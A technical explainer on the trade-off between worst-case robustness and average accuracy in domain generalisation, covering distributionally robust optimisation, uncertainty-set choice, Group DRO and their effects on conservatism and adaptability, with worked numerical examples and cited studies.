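# Trade-offs between worst-case robustness and adaptability in domain generalisation

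## Domains, distribution shift and what makes a model conservative

Domain generalisation is a branch of machine learning that trains a model on data from several sources so that it will work on sources not seen in training. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic model wants it to work on its own patients, even though the developer trained it on patients elsewhere. The developer has to choose between making the model as accurate as possible on average across the hospitals that might buy it and minimising its errors in the hospital where it performs worst. These aims often conflict, and most methods in the field have a setting that controls the balance between them. Too much protection against the worst case lowers accuracy in ordinary hospitals and may make the model harder to retrain later.

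### Domains, risk and shift

A domain is a source of data, or a condition under which data are collected, with its own distribution of inputs and labels. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) uses wildlife photographs in which each camera trap is a domain. The model is trained on photographs from 243 cameras to distinguish 182 animal species, then tested on photographs from 48 new cameras.

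A model's risk in a domain is its expected loss there, Rₑ(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where e is the domain, f the model, X an input, Y the true label and ℓ a loss function that scores each error. Computing this expectation exactly would require the whole distribution, so ordinary training instead minimises the average loss over the training examples. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that carefully implemented ERM was hard to beat in domain generalisation.

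Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) allows for two kinds. The inputs can change while their labels stay the same, as when photos of foxes come from a new camera in a snowy forest. The relation between input and label can also change, as when the same fever usually means flu in one region and malaria in another. If only the inputs change, a flexible enough model with enough data can be the best model in every domain, so there is no trade-off. A trade-off arises when the same input needs different answers in different domains, or when the model is too limited or has too little data to fit them all.

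A developer's options for handling a domain shift depend on when data from the new domain become available. In domain generalisation, none are available before deployment, so the developer can only train for unseen domains, as *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection across domains, points out. In domain adaptation, the developer has some data from the target domain, usually with few or no labels. *Domain Generalizable Continual Learning* (2025) describes test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts to single test examples or small batches as they arrive. *Domain Generalization for Time Series* (2026), a study of drilling data, notes that a developer who trained a model without target data can still fine-tune it later if a few labelled examples become available.

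Continual learning is a different problem, in which tasks arrive in sequence and the model has to learn each new one (plasticity) without forgetting the old ones (stability). *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025) distinguishes it from domain adaptation by where the model has to perform well. Continual learning requires good performance on both the source and target domains, while domain adaptation requires it only on the target, so an adapted model can forget the source.

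### The average case and the worst case

The average-case objective is to choose the model f that minimises E[Rₑ(f)], the expected risk over the domains that might come up. This requires some estimate of how often each domain occurs. The worst-case objective is to choose the f that minimises maxₑ Rₑ(f), the largest risk in any domain, which doesn't depend on those frequencies.

The second objective matters because average error doesn't show how much error varies between domains. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) give the extreme case in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, where a classifier with an average error of 0.25 can be perfect in three quarters of domains and always wrong in the rest.

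The two objectives can favour very different predictions, as a small example shows. Suppose domain A occurs 90% of the time and its target is always 0, while domain B occurs 10% of the time and its target is always 10. The model gets no input that identifies the domain, so it can only predict a single constant, c. With squared-error loss, the risk is c² in A and (10 − c)² in B.

The average risk is 0.9c² + 0.1(10 − c)², which simplifies to (c − 1)² + 9 and is smallest at c = 1. Raising c from 0 towards 10 increases the risk on A and reduces it on B, so the worst-case risk, which is the larger of the two, is smallest where they are equal, at c = 5.

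| Prediction | Risk in A | Risk in B | Average risk | Largest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 (average case) | 1 | 81 | 9 | 81 |
| c = 5 (worst case) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Any constant between 1 and 5 is a compromise, while a constant outside that range is worse on both counts.

The worst-case solution, c = 5, is also the average-case solution for a world in which B comes up half the time. Worst-case training here therefore amounts to acting as if B were five times as common as it is, which is reasonable if the 10% figure is doubtful but wasteful if there are good grounds for it. ERM weights domains by their share of the training set, so it isn't automatically the average-case method. If an engineer collected equal numbers of examples from A and B, ERM would also return 5, without any robust training.

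Collecting more data only sometimes settles the frequencies. In *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024) distinguish the uncertainty that comes from a finite sample from the uncertainty about where a model will be used. Their engineer has records from hospitals across Europe but doesn't know whether doctors will use the software inside or outside Europe, and more European records won't answer that. They treat the choice between average and worst case as a judgement that the doctor is often better placed to make than the engineer.

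### Why the worst case needs limits

In the example, the worst case was easy to find because there were only two domains. Adding a third domain with a target of 100 moves the worst-case answer to c = 50 and raises the risk in A, still by far the most common domain, from 25 to 2,500. If the target can be any number, the largest risk is infinite for every c, and the objective can no longer be used to distinguish a good model from a bad one.

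Classification has the same problem. For any classifier that assigns one label to each input, there is a conceivable domain in which every label is wrong, so all such classifiers have a worst-case error of 100%. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) therefore start *A causal framework for distribution generalization* from the point that generalisation is impossible if the test distribution may be arbitrary. Eastwood and colleagues likewise say that the worst-case problem is impossible to solve from a finite set of training domains without restrictions on how domains may differ.

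Every worst-case method therefore adds a restriction. Li and colleagues mention two common ones, that any new domain is a mixture of the known ones or that the candidate models are in some sense invariant across domains. Christiansen and colleagues instead describe the possible domains as interventions in a causal model, which change some variables but leave the mechanism that produces the label the same. These assumptions limit how bad the worst case can be. In the experiments of *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025), two classifiers kept their good performance in every target domain compatible with the stated assumptions, while a third reached 90% error in the worst of them. These results could change under different assumptions.

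In *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025) studied models that output a set of possible labels and succeed in a domain if that set rarely omits the correct one. They proved that for linear models with more than one input variable and no restriction on the domains, no number of training domains guarantees that success on those domains carries over to new ones. A finite number is enough if the inputs belonging to each label follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution whose shape stays the same across domains up to scale. The required number grows with the count of input variables and the square of the number of labels.

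Dwork and colleagues got a more positive result from a seemingly weaker assumption. They assume only that some classifier in the class has tolerable error, say 0.3, in every domain, and that training and test domains are drawn at random from the same pool. Any class of classifiers that is learnable in the ordinary sense is then also learnable across domains. This doesn't contradict the negative result of Tsibulsky and colleagues, partly because that result concerns a hard threshold, while Dwork and colleagues allow a margin between the error the best classifier achieves and the error they promise. Both teams' positive results cover nearly all new domains but guarantee nothing in the small fraction left over, so they are weaker than a true worst-case guarantee.

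### Regret, conservatism and the settings that control it

Regret is a model's risk minus the lowest risk attainable in the same domain or on the same criterion. In the example, c = 5 has an average risk of 25, and the lowest attainable average is 9, so its regret on the average-case criterion is 16. For c = 1, the largest risk is 81, and the lowest attainable is 25, so its regret on the worst-case criterion is 56.

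Conservatism is the degree to which a method gives up performance in likely conditions to limit loss in unfavourable ones. Moving from c = 1 to c = 5 raises average risk by 16 points and lowers worst-case risk by 56. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how harmful an error in B would be and how much one trusts the 10% figure.

Regret is also a better measure than raw risk when domains differ in noise, because raw risk includes noise that no model can predict. Suppose the targets in B scatter around 10 with a variance of 40. The risk in B becomes (10 − c)² + 40, and the prediction that minimises the worst-case risk moves from 5 to 7, where both risks are 49. The risk in A nearly doubles only because B is noisier. Regret within each domain excludes this noise, so the 40 is subtracted from B's risk and minimising the largest regret still gives 5.

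Agarwal and Zhang (2022) demonstrated the general point with a small example in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*. One domain always yields 0.1, the other yields 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the candidate predictions are 0.3 and 0.6. The prediction 0.6 has the lower worst-case risk, 0.26 compared with 0.29, but its regret in the noiseless domain is 0.21. The prediction 0.3 has a regret of at most 0.03 in either domain. They also constructed an example in which minimising regret selects what is arguably the worse model.

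Researchers have several complaints about over-conservative models. Eastwood and colleagues object that worst-case outcomes are unlikely in practice. Tsibulsky and colleagues imagine a diagnostic system with a steady 60% accuracy across patient populations, which may be too low for anyone to use. Christiansen and colleagues report a similar criticism, that models relying only on the causes of the label guard against arbitrarily strong changes when real changes may be bounded. But the case against average-case training is easy to overstate. Eastwood and colleagues wrote that average-case predictors "provably" lack robustness, whereas *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that restates the same set-up, makes the milder claim that they "can" lack it. The milder claim is right, because where the domains nearly agree, the average-case predictor is fine in all of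 them.

Any setting that controls a method's conservatism is a protection parameter, and there are four main kinds:

- The radius is the size of an uncertainty set, meaning the set of distributions the method guards against, often everything within some distance of the training distribution.
- The weight on the worst domain says how much extra importance training gives to domains with larger errors, as in Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation).
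- The quantile or tail level says what share of domains the model must do well in, or how much of the bad tail counts, as with the quantile risk of Eastwood and colleagues and the conditional value at risk (CVaR) that Singh and colleagues use.
- The strength of an invariance penalty says how heavily training punishes a model for behaving differently across domains; in the version that *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) sets out, the penalty is the variance of the domain risks times a chosen weight.

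### Lost accuracy and lost adaptability

A conservative model can lose accuracy in the domains it will mostly encounter, as in the table, where the risk in A rises from 1 to 25. It can also lose the ability to adapt, or improve once data from a new domain arrive, but this doesn't follow from the loss of accuracy.

The constant c can also learn from labelled examples in domain A by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves c a little in the direction that reduces the loss. With a step size of 0.1, each step closes 20% of the gap between c and the target, wherever c starts. The conservative model starts at 5 and needs about eight steps to reach 1, where the other model starts. This delay comes entirely from its worse starting accuracy, since both models improve at the same rate. If the new data come from B, the conservative model is ahead, because it starts 5 away from the target, compared with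 9 for the other model.

Unlike a constant predictor, a real model can lose useful information about its input when it is made more conservative. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz divide a predictor into a featuriser, which turns the input into features, and a classifier, which turns the features into an answer. Conservatism can act on either part.

A regression experiment by Eastwood and colleagues shows the milder case. One input, X₁, causes the label, and another, X₂, is an effect of the label. X₂ predicts the label better, but its reliability varies across domains. As they raised the protection parameter towards the worst case, the coefficient on X₁ approached 1, the coefficient on X₂ approached 0, and the model became less accurate. But X₂ is still an input, so if it is reliable in the next domain, refitting the two coefficients lets the model use it again. If a neural network's featuriser has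 stopped computing anything like X₂, refitting the classifier on top can't recover it. That requires retraining the featuriser, which usually takes far more data. The two models could have the same risk in every domain at deployment and still adapt very differently.

There is some evidence that robust training can make networks drop features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) compares ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the model learns from inputs deliberately altered to raise its loss. The adversarially trained models dropped more features at every level of sparsity tested. However, adversarial training protects against small alterations of the input, which isn't the same as protection against a bad domain, and the number of dropped features doesn't measure how well a model learns afterwards.

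*Sandwich-Residuals* (2026) instead freezes a world model (a model that predicts how its surroundings will change, for use in planning) and, after a shift, trains only light corrections to its inputs and outputs. In simulation, this can make the frozen model useful again, though the gains were modest in one set of tasks. The method assumes that the model's representation still contains the information needed in the new conditions. If this is true of a conservative model, its poor accuracy may take little training to correct.

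## Uncertainty sets and the effect of their size

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model to minimise its largest risk over an uncertainty set. If Q is that set, the objective is to choose the model f that minimises

max over q in Q of E_q[ℓ(f(X), Y)].

Researchers usually describe this as a game between a learner and an imagined adversary. The learner proposes a model, the adversary picks the distribution in Q that gives that model the highest expected loss, and the learner wants the model with the lowest such loss. If Q contains only the training distribution, the adversary has no choice and DRO is the same as ERM. A larger Q gives the adversary more options and usually makes the resulting model more conservative.

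*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock to order when the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand. Very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so sets like Scarf's always include implausible ones. *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity* (Tsang and Shehadeh, 2024) points out that in the worst case of his problem, demand takes only two values. Much later work therefore uses a ball, the set of all distributions within a given radius of a reference distribution, which is usually that of the training data. The distance measure determines which distributions the adversary can choose.

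### Reweighting data and moving it

An f-divergence between distributions q and p is the average under p of f(q/p), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so identical distributions have divergence zero. (This f is not the model.) Choosing f(x) = x log x gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and f(x) = (x − 1)² gives the chi-square divergence, which for a finite list of outcomes is the sum of (q − p)²/p.

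With a ball of this kind, the adversary can only reweight what is already in the training data. Rare cases can become common, but anything with zero probability under p still has zero probability under q. If a developer has scans from ten hospitals, the ball includes distributions in which the hardest scans come up more often, but not those containing images from a new scanner that look unlike any of the old ones.

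The Wasserstein distance instead measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. *Mean Robust Optimization* (2022) gives the standard definition as the smallest value of (E‖u − v‖ʳ)^(1/r) over all ways of pairing points u from one distribution with points v from the other, where r is usually 1 or 2. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) notes that this makes the distance suitable for comparing distributions with no points in common, so a Wasserstein ball can include the images from the new scanner.

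The extra freedom can be excessive. In the two-domain example, where one case in ten comes from B, a radius of 1 with r = 1 lets the adversary move a further tenth of all cases from A's target of 0 to B's target of 10. It can instead move every case in B from 10 to 20, a target that neither domain has produced, or send one case in a thousand to a target of about 1,000, which adds about 1,000 to the expected squared error. Within the same radius, moving fewer cases farther raises the error without limit, so this ball is useless with squared loss. Setting r = 2, which limits the average squared distance instead, prevents this.

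Total variation is another common distance. With a radius of α, the adversary can move a fraction α of the probability anywhere.

### Sampling error and real change

The radius can represent either kind of uncertainty that Singh and colleagues distinguish, sampling error or doubt about where the model will be used. Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, point out that sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of samples n grows, while the effect of a real change in distribution typically remains.

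To guard against sampling error, a developer picks a confidence level, often 95%, and makes the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with that probability. As data accumulate, the radius shrinks towards zero and DRO becomes ordinary optimisation under the true distribution. If the developer is worried about real change between domains, the radius instead limits how far the next domain may lie from the training domains, and a larger training set is no reason to reduce it. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, keep the radius fixed for this reason and contrast this with earlier work in which it shrinks as the training set grows.

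In the two-domain example, suppose the 10% figure for B comes from a random sample of n cases. Its standard error is 0.3/√n, and a chi-square ball that extends two standard errors either side, for roughly 95% confidence, has a radius of 4/n. With 100 cases, the adversary can raise B's share to 16%, which moves the best constant prediction from 1 to 1.6. With 10,000 cases, it can raise the share only to 10.6%, and the best prediction is 1.06. But if the developer plans to sell the model in a region where B might be twice as common, the ball has to include a share of 20%, which requires a radius of 1/9 whatever the sample size.

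A 95% confidence level is no evidence that a model is safe in a new hospital, because it only covers the chance that the sample misrepresents the hospitals it came from. In *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026) object to fixed confidence levels even for sampling error, because there is no reason to expect a level such as 95% to produce good performance on new data.

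The confidence level also depends on what the ball has to contain. For linear models, *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) derives its guarantee from a ball that contains the distribution of a weighted sum of the variables. It describes bounds that require the ball to contain the whole distribution of the variables as naive.

With several data sources, one option is to draw a ball around each and guard only against distributions that lie in all of them. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2024) gives this intersection a confidence level of one minus the sum of the balls' failure probabilities, so three balls at 95% each guarantee only 85% together. The method requires some bound on the distance between the target and each source. If the target matches one source and nothing is known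 about how the others relate to it, the other data don't help.

Chan and colleagues study an uncertainty set defined by a KL radius, which accounts for sampling error, and a total-variation fraction, which accounts for corruption or shift. They measure KL in the opposite direction from Hu and colleagues, which lets the adversary put probability where the data have none. They prove that no smaller set gives the same coverage without assumptions about the shape of the true distribution. But if the loss is unbounded, the worst-case risk is infinite whenever either parameter is positive, because the set then allows a little probability on arbitrarily bad outcomes. They therefore attribute the conservatism of DRO to the lack of assumptions about the data rather than to the worst-case objective.

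### What a larger radius costs

The effect of the radius can be calculated for a chi-square ball in the two-domain example. If B's share is 0.1 + t, the distance from the training distribution is t²/0.9 + t²/0.1 = t²/0.09, so a ball of radius ρ limits t to at most 0.3√ρ. As long as B has the larger risk, the adversary raises B's share to 0.1 + 0.3√ρ. The best prediction is ten times that share, so c = 1 + 3√ρ.

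| Radius ρ | Largest share of B | Prediction c | Average risk | Largest risk in a domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 | 9 | 81 |
| 1/9 | 20% | 2 | 10 | 64 |
| 4/9 | 30% | 3 | 13 | 49 |
| 1 | 40% | 4 | 18 | 36 |
| 16/9 (about 1.78) | 50% | 5 | 25 | 25 |

As c grows, each reduction in the largest risk comes with a larger increase in the average risk. Moving from c = 1 to c = 2 lowers the largest risk by 17 points and raises the average by 1, while moving from c = 4 to c = 5 lowers the largest risk by 11 points and raises the average by 7.

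Beyond a radius of about 1.78, c stays at 5, because the two domains have the same risk there and the adversary cannot raise it by shifting weight between them. The ball keeps growing until, at a radius of 9, it contains every mixture of A and B, which is the set that Group DRO uses. Doubling the radius can therefore have a large effect or none, depending on the starting radius.

### Average risk plus sensitivity

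For a fixed model, the worst-case risk over a small chi-square ball of radius ρ equals the average risk plus √ρ times the standard deviation of the risks across domains. In the example, c = 1 has an average risk of 9 and a standard deviation of 24, so its worst-case risk at a radius of 1/9 is 9 + 24/3 = 17. For c = 2, the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 18, so the worst-case risk is 10 + 18/3 = 16, and c = 2 is the better choice at this radius. DRO with a small ball is therefore closely related to an invariance penalty on the variance of the domain risks.

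Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2020), in *Worst-Case Sensitivity*, extended this to many other sets. They define worst-case sensitivity as the rate at which a model's worst-case expected loss rises as the set starts to grow from nothing. When the radius ε is small, the worst-case loss is approximately

average loss + g(ε) × worst-case sensitivity,

where g(ε) is √ε for smooth f-divergences such as KL and chi-square, and ε for the other sets they examined. The sensitivity is proportional to the standard deviation of the loss for smooth f-divergences and to the gap between the largest and smallest loss for total variation. For Wasserstein distance, it is the steepest rate at which the loss can rise as a data point moves.

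The type of set thus determines what kind of variation DRO reduces, and the radius determines how much average performance it gives up to do so. A poorly chosen set can produce a decision that is less robust than the ERM solution by another measure. For example, one set in the 2020 paper limits how much the adversary can multiply the probability of any outcome, and its sensitivity is the gap between the average loss and the smallest loss. A decision can narrow that gap by giving up its best outcomes while its worst outcomes get worse. In the paper's inventory problem, one form of Wasserstein sensitivity was the same for every order quantity, so a small Wasserstein ball gives no reason to change the order.

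The expansion also explains why the first bit of protection raises the average risk so little. ERM minimises the average risk, so a small step away from its solution raises the average only in proportion to the square of the step, while the spread changes in proportion to the step itself. Moving c from 1 to 1.1 raises the average risk from 9 to 9.01, or about 0.1%, and reduces the variance of the risk by about 5%.

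Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, proved a general version of this for new data from the same population. A little robustness reduces the variance of the outcome by almost an order of magnitude more than it changes the average outcome. They penalise distance from the training data instead of capping it, with a multiplier δ in place of the radius. In logistic regression on a breast cancer dataset with 569 cases, δ = 0.2 improved the average log-likelihood by about 1.1% and reduced the variance by 33%, compared with no robustness. On a portfolio of ten assets with 50 months of data, δ = 3 reduced the variance by 42% and the investor's expected utility by only 0.07%.

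These trade-offs are good, but they have been shown only under narrow conditions. The theorem requires a concave reward, which corresponds to a convex loss, so it doesn't directly apply to neural networks. It also holds only for large samples and small δ. In the experiments, as δ increased, average reward fell faster and variance fell more slowly, and the usual confidence levels of 90% to 99% gave portfolios at the conservative end of the range. Most importantly for domain generalisation, the new data came from the same population as the old, so the figures don't show how much a little robustness helps after a shift.

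### When DRO returns the ordinary classifier

In classification, an f-divergence ball may provide no protection. Hu and colleagues proved this for the standard form of f-divergence DRO, in which the adversary can give each training example its own weight.

The argument is simplest for the error rate, which counts each prediction as 0 if it's right and 1 if it's wrong. The adversary raises the error rate by moving weight from correct predictions to wrong ones. Because all wrong predictions count equally, the worst-case error depends only on how much of the training distribution the classifier gets wrong, not on which cases it gets wrong. For a chi-square ball of radius δ and a classifier with error rate R, the worst-case error is R + √(δR(1 − R)), capped at 100%. With δ = 0.5, an error rate of 10% becomes 31% and 12% becomes 35%. At any radius, the classifier with the lowest ordinary error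 also has the lowest worst-case error, unless every candidate has reached the cap.

In practice, developers train on a smooth substitute for the error rate, such as the logistic loss, because the error rate changes in jumps. Hu and colleagues showed that, for a broad class of substitute losses, DRO has a solution that predicts the same labels as the best ordinary classifier if the model is fully flexible and the training distribution is known exactly. They also showed that, for finite data and any model with a single numerical output, including a neural network, every point where robust training can settle is also one where ordinary training can settle with a steeper loss. A steeper loss puts more weight on badly misclassified examples. This makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers, but training generally still fits it to the training distribution.

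Hu and colleagues identify two reasons why the DRO classifier is no more cautious than the ERM one. The first is that the loss used in training differs from the error rate that matters afterwards. In regression, where the two are usually the same, DRO can produce a robust model, although outliers can still distort it. The second is that separate weights give the adversary too much freedom. Hu and colleagues call the result "too pessimistic", which is confusing because the classifier is no more cautious than before.

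One remedy is to sort the data into groups and let the adversary change only each group's share. Suppose one classifier is wrong in 5% of cases in group A and 55% in group B, an average of 10%, while a second is wrong in 12% of cases in both. If the adversary can weight every example separately, their worst-case errors are 31% and 35%, which favours the first classifier. If it can change only the shares of A and B, the first classifier's worst-case error is 21% and the second's is 12%.

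Hu and colleagues tested this on eight datasets with linear classifiers and a radius of 0.5, measuring the worst-case error after a shift in the shares of classes or sub-categories. DRO with separate weights had a higher worst-case error than ERM in nine of twelve comparisons and a lower one in two. With weights tied within groups, the worst-case error on the Adult dataset fell from 30.4% to 19.1%, while the ordinary error rose from 15.3% to 18.7%. On Satimage, with the classes as groups, the ordinary error rose from 25.2% to 32.2%, but the worst-case error stayed at about 39.5%.

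### Large sets and low confidence

A larger radius can make the predicted probability less useful even when it leaves the predicted label unchanged. Suppose 90% of training patients with a certain test result are healthy and 10% are ill. ERM with the usual log loss predicts a 10% chance of illness. If the adversary can alter this proportion within a chi-square ball, the best robust prediction is the proportion in the ball closest to an even split, which gives a 20% chance of illness at a radius of 1/9, 40% at a radius of 1, and 50% from about 1.78 onwards. The predicted label is "healthy" at every radius below 1.78, but a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy would want to know whether the risk is 10% or 40%.

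Wasserstein balls have a similar effect through the slope of the loss. In logistic regression, this slope can't exceed the overall size of the model's weights, so shrinking the weights limits the damage from moving data points. If the weights reach zero and there is no constant term, the model predicts 50% for every input.

*Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally Robust Learning* (2019) found that a model can become useless before the Wasserstein ball is large enough to contain the true distribution. A Wasserstein-robust logistic regression, trained on 20 labelled samples from a breast cancer dataset, lost all confidence in its predictions at a radius much smaller than the distance to the true distribution. Any radius small enough to give a useful model was therefore too small for the robustness guarantee. The paper attributes this to the ball's volume, which grows so rapidly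 with the radius that the model has to be robust to an enormous variety of distributions, most of which it will never encounter. It proposes adding unlabelled data, which are often easier to collect.

### Changing the shape of the set

If implausible distributions cause the trouble, removing them should make a large radius less harmful. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Data Geometry* (Liu, Wu and colleagues) does this by changing the distance used to define the ball. Real data usually occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs, just as photographs make up a small part of all possible grids of pixels. The paper's geometric Wasserstein distance moves probability along this region, known as the data manifold, so the adversary can't move it through inputs that don't resemble real data.

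Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization*, instead learn the shape of the set from the domains. They assume that the observed and future domains are random draws from the same source of distributions. They use a kernel, a function that measures similarity, to represent each domain as a point in an abstract space, and fit a ball around the points. A single parameter controls how conservative the ball is. The set of all mixtures of the known domains has no such parameter, which can make it overly conservative. Another alternative, the intersection of Wasserstein balls around each domain, requires knowing how far the target is from each one, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of domains. Li, Xu and colleagues report better results than these alternatives on stock-ordering and portfolio problems. Their guarantees depend on the future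 domain being a typical draw, so they don't cover a hospital unlike anything in the pool.

Another approach is to exclude the most extreme cases from the worst-case calculation. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) starts from a classical model in which a fraction ε of future cases can come from anywhere. The possible distributions form a credal set, meaning a closed, convex set whose members are not weighted. The worst-case risk is (1 − ε) times the average loss plus ε times the largest possible loss, so it is infinite if the loss has no upper limit. To avoid this, the method uses part of the data to fit the shape of a "bulk" region and the rest to make the region large enough to contain, say, 99% of the true distribution with high confidence. In the worst-case calculation, the fraction ε can then come only from inside this region.

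Suppose the third domain from the earlier example, with its target of 100, supplied one case in a thousand. A bulk that stopped at 10 would leave it out, and the prediction would be between 1 and 5, depending on ε, instead of 50. The domain could still occur, and although Chen and colleagues bound the risk outside the bulk separately, their bound depends on quantities that generally can't be determined from the training data.

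They tested the method on house prices by training linear models on the eastern half of California and testing them on the western fifth, leaving out the area between them. The method's average error was about $107,000, compared with $123,000 for Wasserstein DRO and $127,000 for ERM. Over the worst 2% of errors, the averages were $239,000, $265,000 and $277,000 respectively. The method was therefore better on average as well as in the tail. This doesn't contradict the trade-off, because all the test data were shifted and ERM's advantage is in the conditions it was trained for.

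A second test used CivilComments, a binary classification dataset of online comments, and measured accuracy in 16 groups defined by identity and label. Here the team combined its method with Group DRO, which minimises the risk of the worst group.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.1% | 2.2% |
| Chi-square DRO | 79.8% | 24.7% |
| Group DRO | 77.0% | 45.6% |
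| Bulk-calibrated Group DRO | 82.8% | 51.6% |

The combined method beat Group DRO on both measures, so part of the drop in performance under Group DRO was avoidable. Removing the extreme examples and then running plain Group DRO gave no improvement, which suggests that the gain came from the new objective. Chi-square DRO was clearly useful for the worst group even though it had no group weights, so the theorem of Hu and colleagues shouldn't be taken to mean that f-divergence DRO never changes a classifier. All the models were linear classifiers on fixed word features, so the results don't show how the method would affect the features a neural network learns.

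The new shape still requires a sensible choice of ε. In a simulated stock-ordering problem with rare surges in demand, Chen and colleagues' method had the best balance of average cost and variability. When the test data had no surges, a large ε made the method too conservative, and some rival methods did better. At its best setting, it performed about as well as they did.

Trimming also requires deciding which extremes to ignore. *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (2023) assumes that some fraction of the training data may be arbitrarily corrupted and designs the set so that these points can't distort the model. But Chan and colleagues point out that DRO normally gives more weight to examples with large losses, while classical robust statistics tries to remove them. They argue that no method can distinguish a corrupted example from a genuine one without assumptions about the true distribution.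 If a hospital has strange records, for example, someone who knows the hospital has to decide whether its database is faulty or it serves the patients that worst-case training is meant to protect.

### Mixing belief with ambiguity

Tsang and Shehadeh keep the uncertainty set unchanged and limit the weight on its worst case. Their model minimises (1 − θ) times the average loss on the training data plus θ times the worst-case loss over any chosen uncertainty set. Setting θ = 0 gives ERM and θ = 1 gives ordinary DRO. Minimising this sum is equivalent to DRO over a smaller set, in which each distribution is a mixture of the training distribution and a member of the original set. They proved that, for most common uncertainty sets, including f-divergence and Wasserstein balls around the training data, each of these smaller sets contains those for lower values of θ.

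They also proved that the lowest attainable value of this objective is a concave function of θ, so when the uncertainty set contains the training distribution, the value rises fastest near θ = 0. They treat this value as a measure of conservatism, and therefore advise setting θ below one half to get halfway between ERM and DRO.

In the two-domain example, with all mixtures of A and B as the original set, the prediction is c = 1 + 9θ until it reaches 5 at θ = 4/9. The objective rises from 9 to 25 and is already halfway, at 17, when θ is 0.13. The average risk there is 10.4, which is 1.4 above its minimum. The objective rises quickly because it puts more weight on bad outcomes, while the model's performance in ordinary conditions has worsened very little.

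## Protecting the worst domain or group

Group DRO minimises the highest risk over all mixtures of the known domains. A mixture's risk is a weighted average of the domains' risks, so it can't exceed the risk of the worst domain, and the method only needs to minimise the largest risk in any known domain. In the two-domain example, it therefore predicts c = 5 however rarely B occurs in the training data. The set of mixtures has no radius to adjust, so the main way to control how conservative the method is is to limit how much weight each domain can receive.

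The method also works for groups that aren't separate sources of data. Many experiments define a group, such as waterbirds photographed on land, by its label and an attribute that can mislead the model.

### How the weights move

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced a training algorithm that much later work builds on. It keeps a weight q_g for each group, and the weights usually start out equal. Training then repeats four steps:

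1. Pick a group at random, pick an example from it and compute the loss ℓ.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(ηℓ), where η is a step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on the example, in proportion to the group's weight.

Suppose the constant predictor starts at c = 1, where the risks are 1 in A and 81 in B, and η is 0.01. One update multiplies A's weight by e^0.01 and B's by e^0.81, which raises B's share from 50% to 69%. The best prediction for those weights is 6.9, so c rises. Once it passes 5, A has the larger risk and starts to regain weight. With small enough steps, c settles at 5, where the risks are equal and the domains' shares of the weight stop changing.

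An earlier version of Group DRO picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. For convex losses, they proved that the error of their gradual version shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T steps if one averages the model's parameters over the whole run.

### Which settings change conservatism

If the loss is convex and training runs to convergence, η and the model's learning rate affect the speed and stability of training but not the solution. With early stopping, they also affect the solution. After T updates from equal weights, each group's weight is proportional to exp(η × its total loss so far). These weights maximise the weighted loss, averaged over the T updates, minus a KL penalty of strength 1/(ηT) for moving away from equal weights. A small η or a short run therefore keeps the weights closer to equal, and the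 penalty weakens as training continues. With η = 0, the weights stay equal and the method is ordinary training on balanced groups.

A permanent penalty does change the solution. The adversary then maximises

Σ q_g R_g − τ KL(q‖p),

where R_g is the model's risk in group g, p is a set of reference weights and τ is the strength of the penalty. The best weights for the adversary are proportional to p_g exp(R_g/τ). As τ approaches zero, the weight goes to the worst group, and as τ grows, the weights return to p. If p gives B its training share of 10%, the prediction in the two-domain example is 2 at τ = 74, 3 at about 30 and 4 at about 11. But if p gives A and B equal weight, the prediction is 5 at every τ, because equal weights already produce the worst-case solution. The choice of reference can matter as much as the strength.

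Khan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ for Speech Representation Learning*, tested a penalty of this kind with equal reference weights. Their speech model learns by predicting which entries in four random codebooks match hidden stretches of audio, and they treated each codebook as a group. Without the penalty, the hardest codebook, with a loss of 3.35, had all the weight at the training step they examined, although the other losses were between 3.29 and 3.31. With the penalty, the weights ranged from 23% to 28%, close to what the formula gives for τ = 1.

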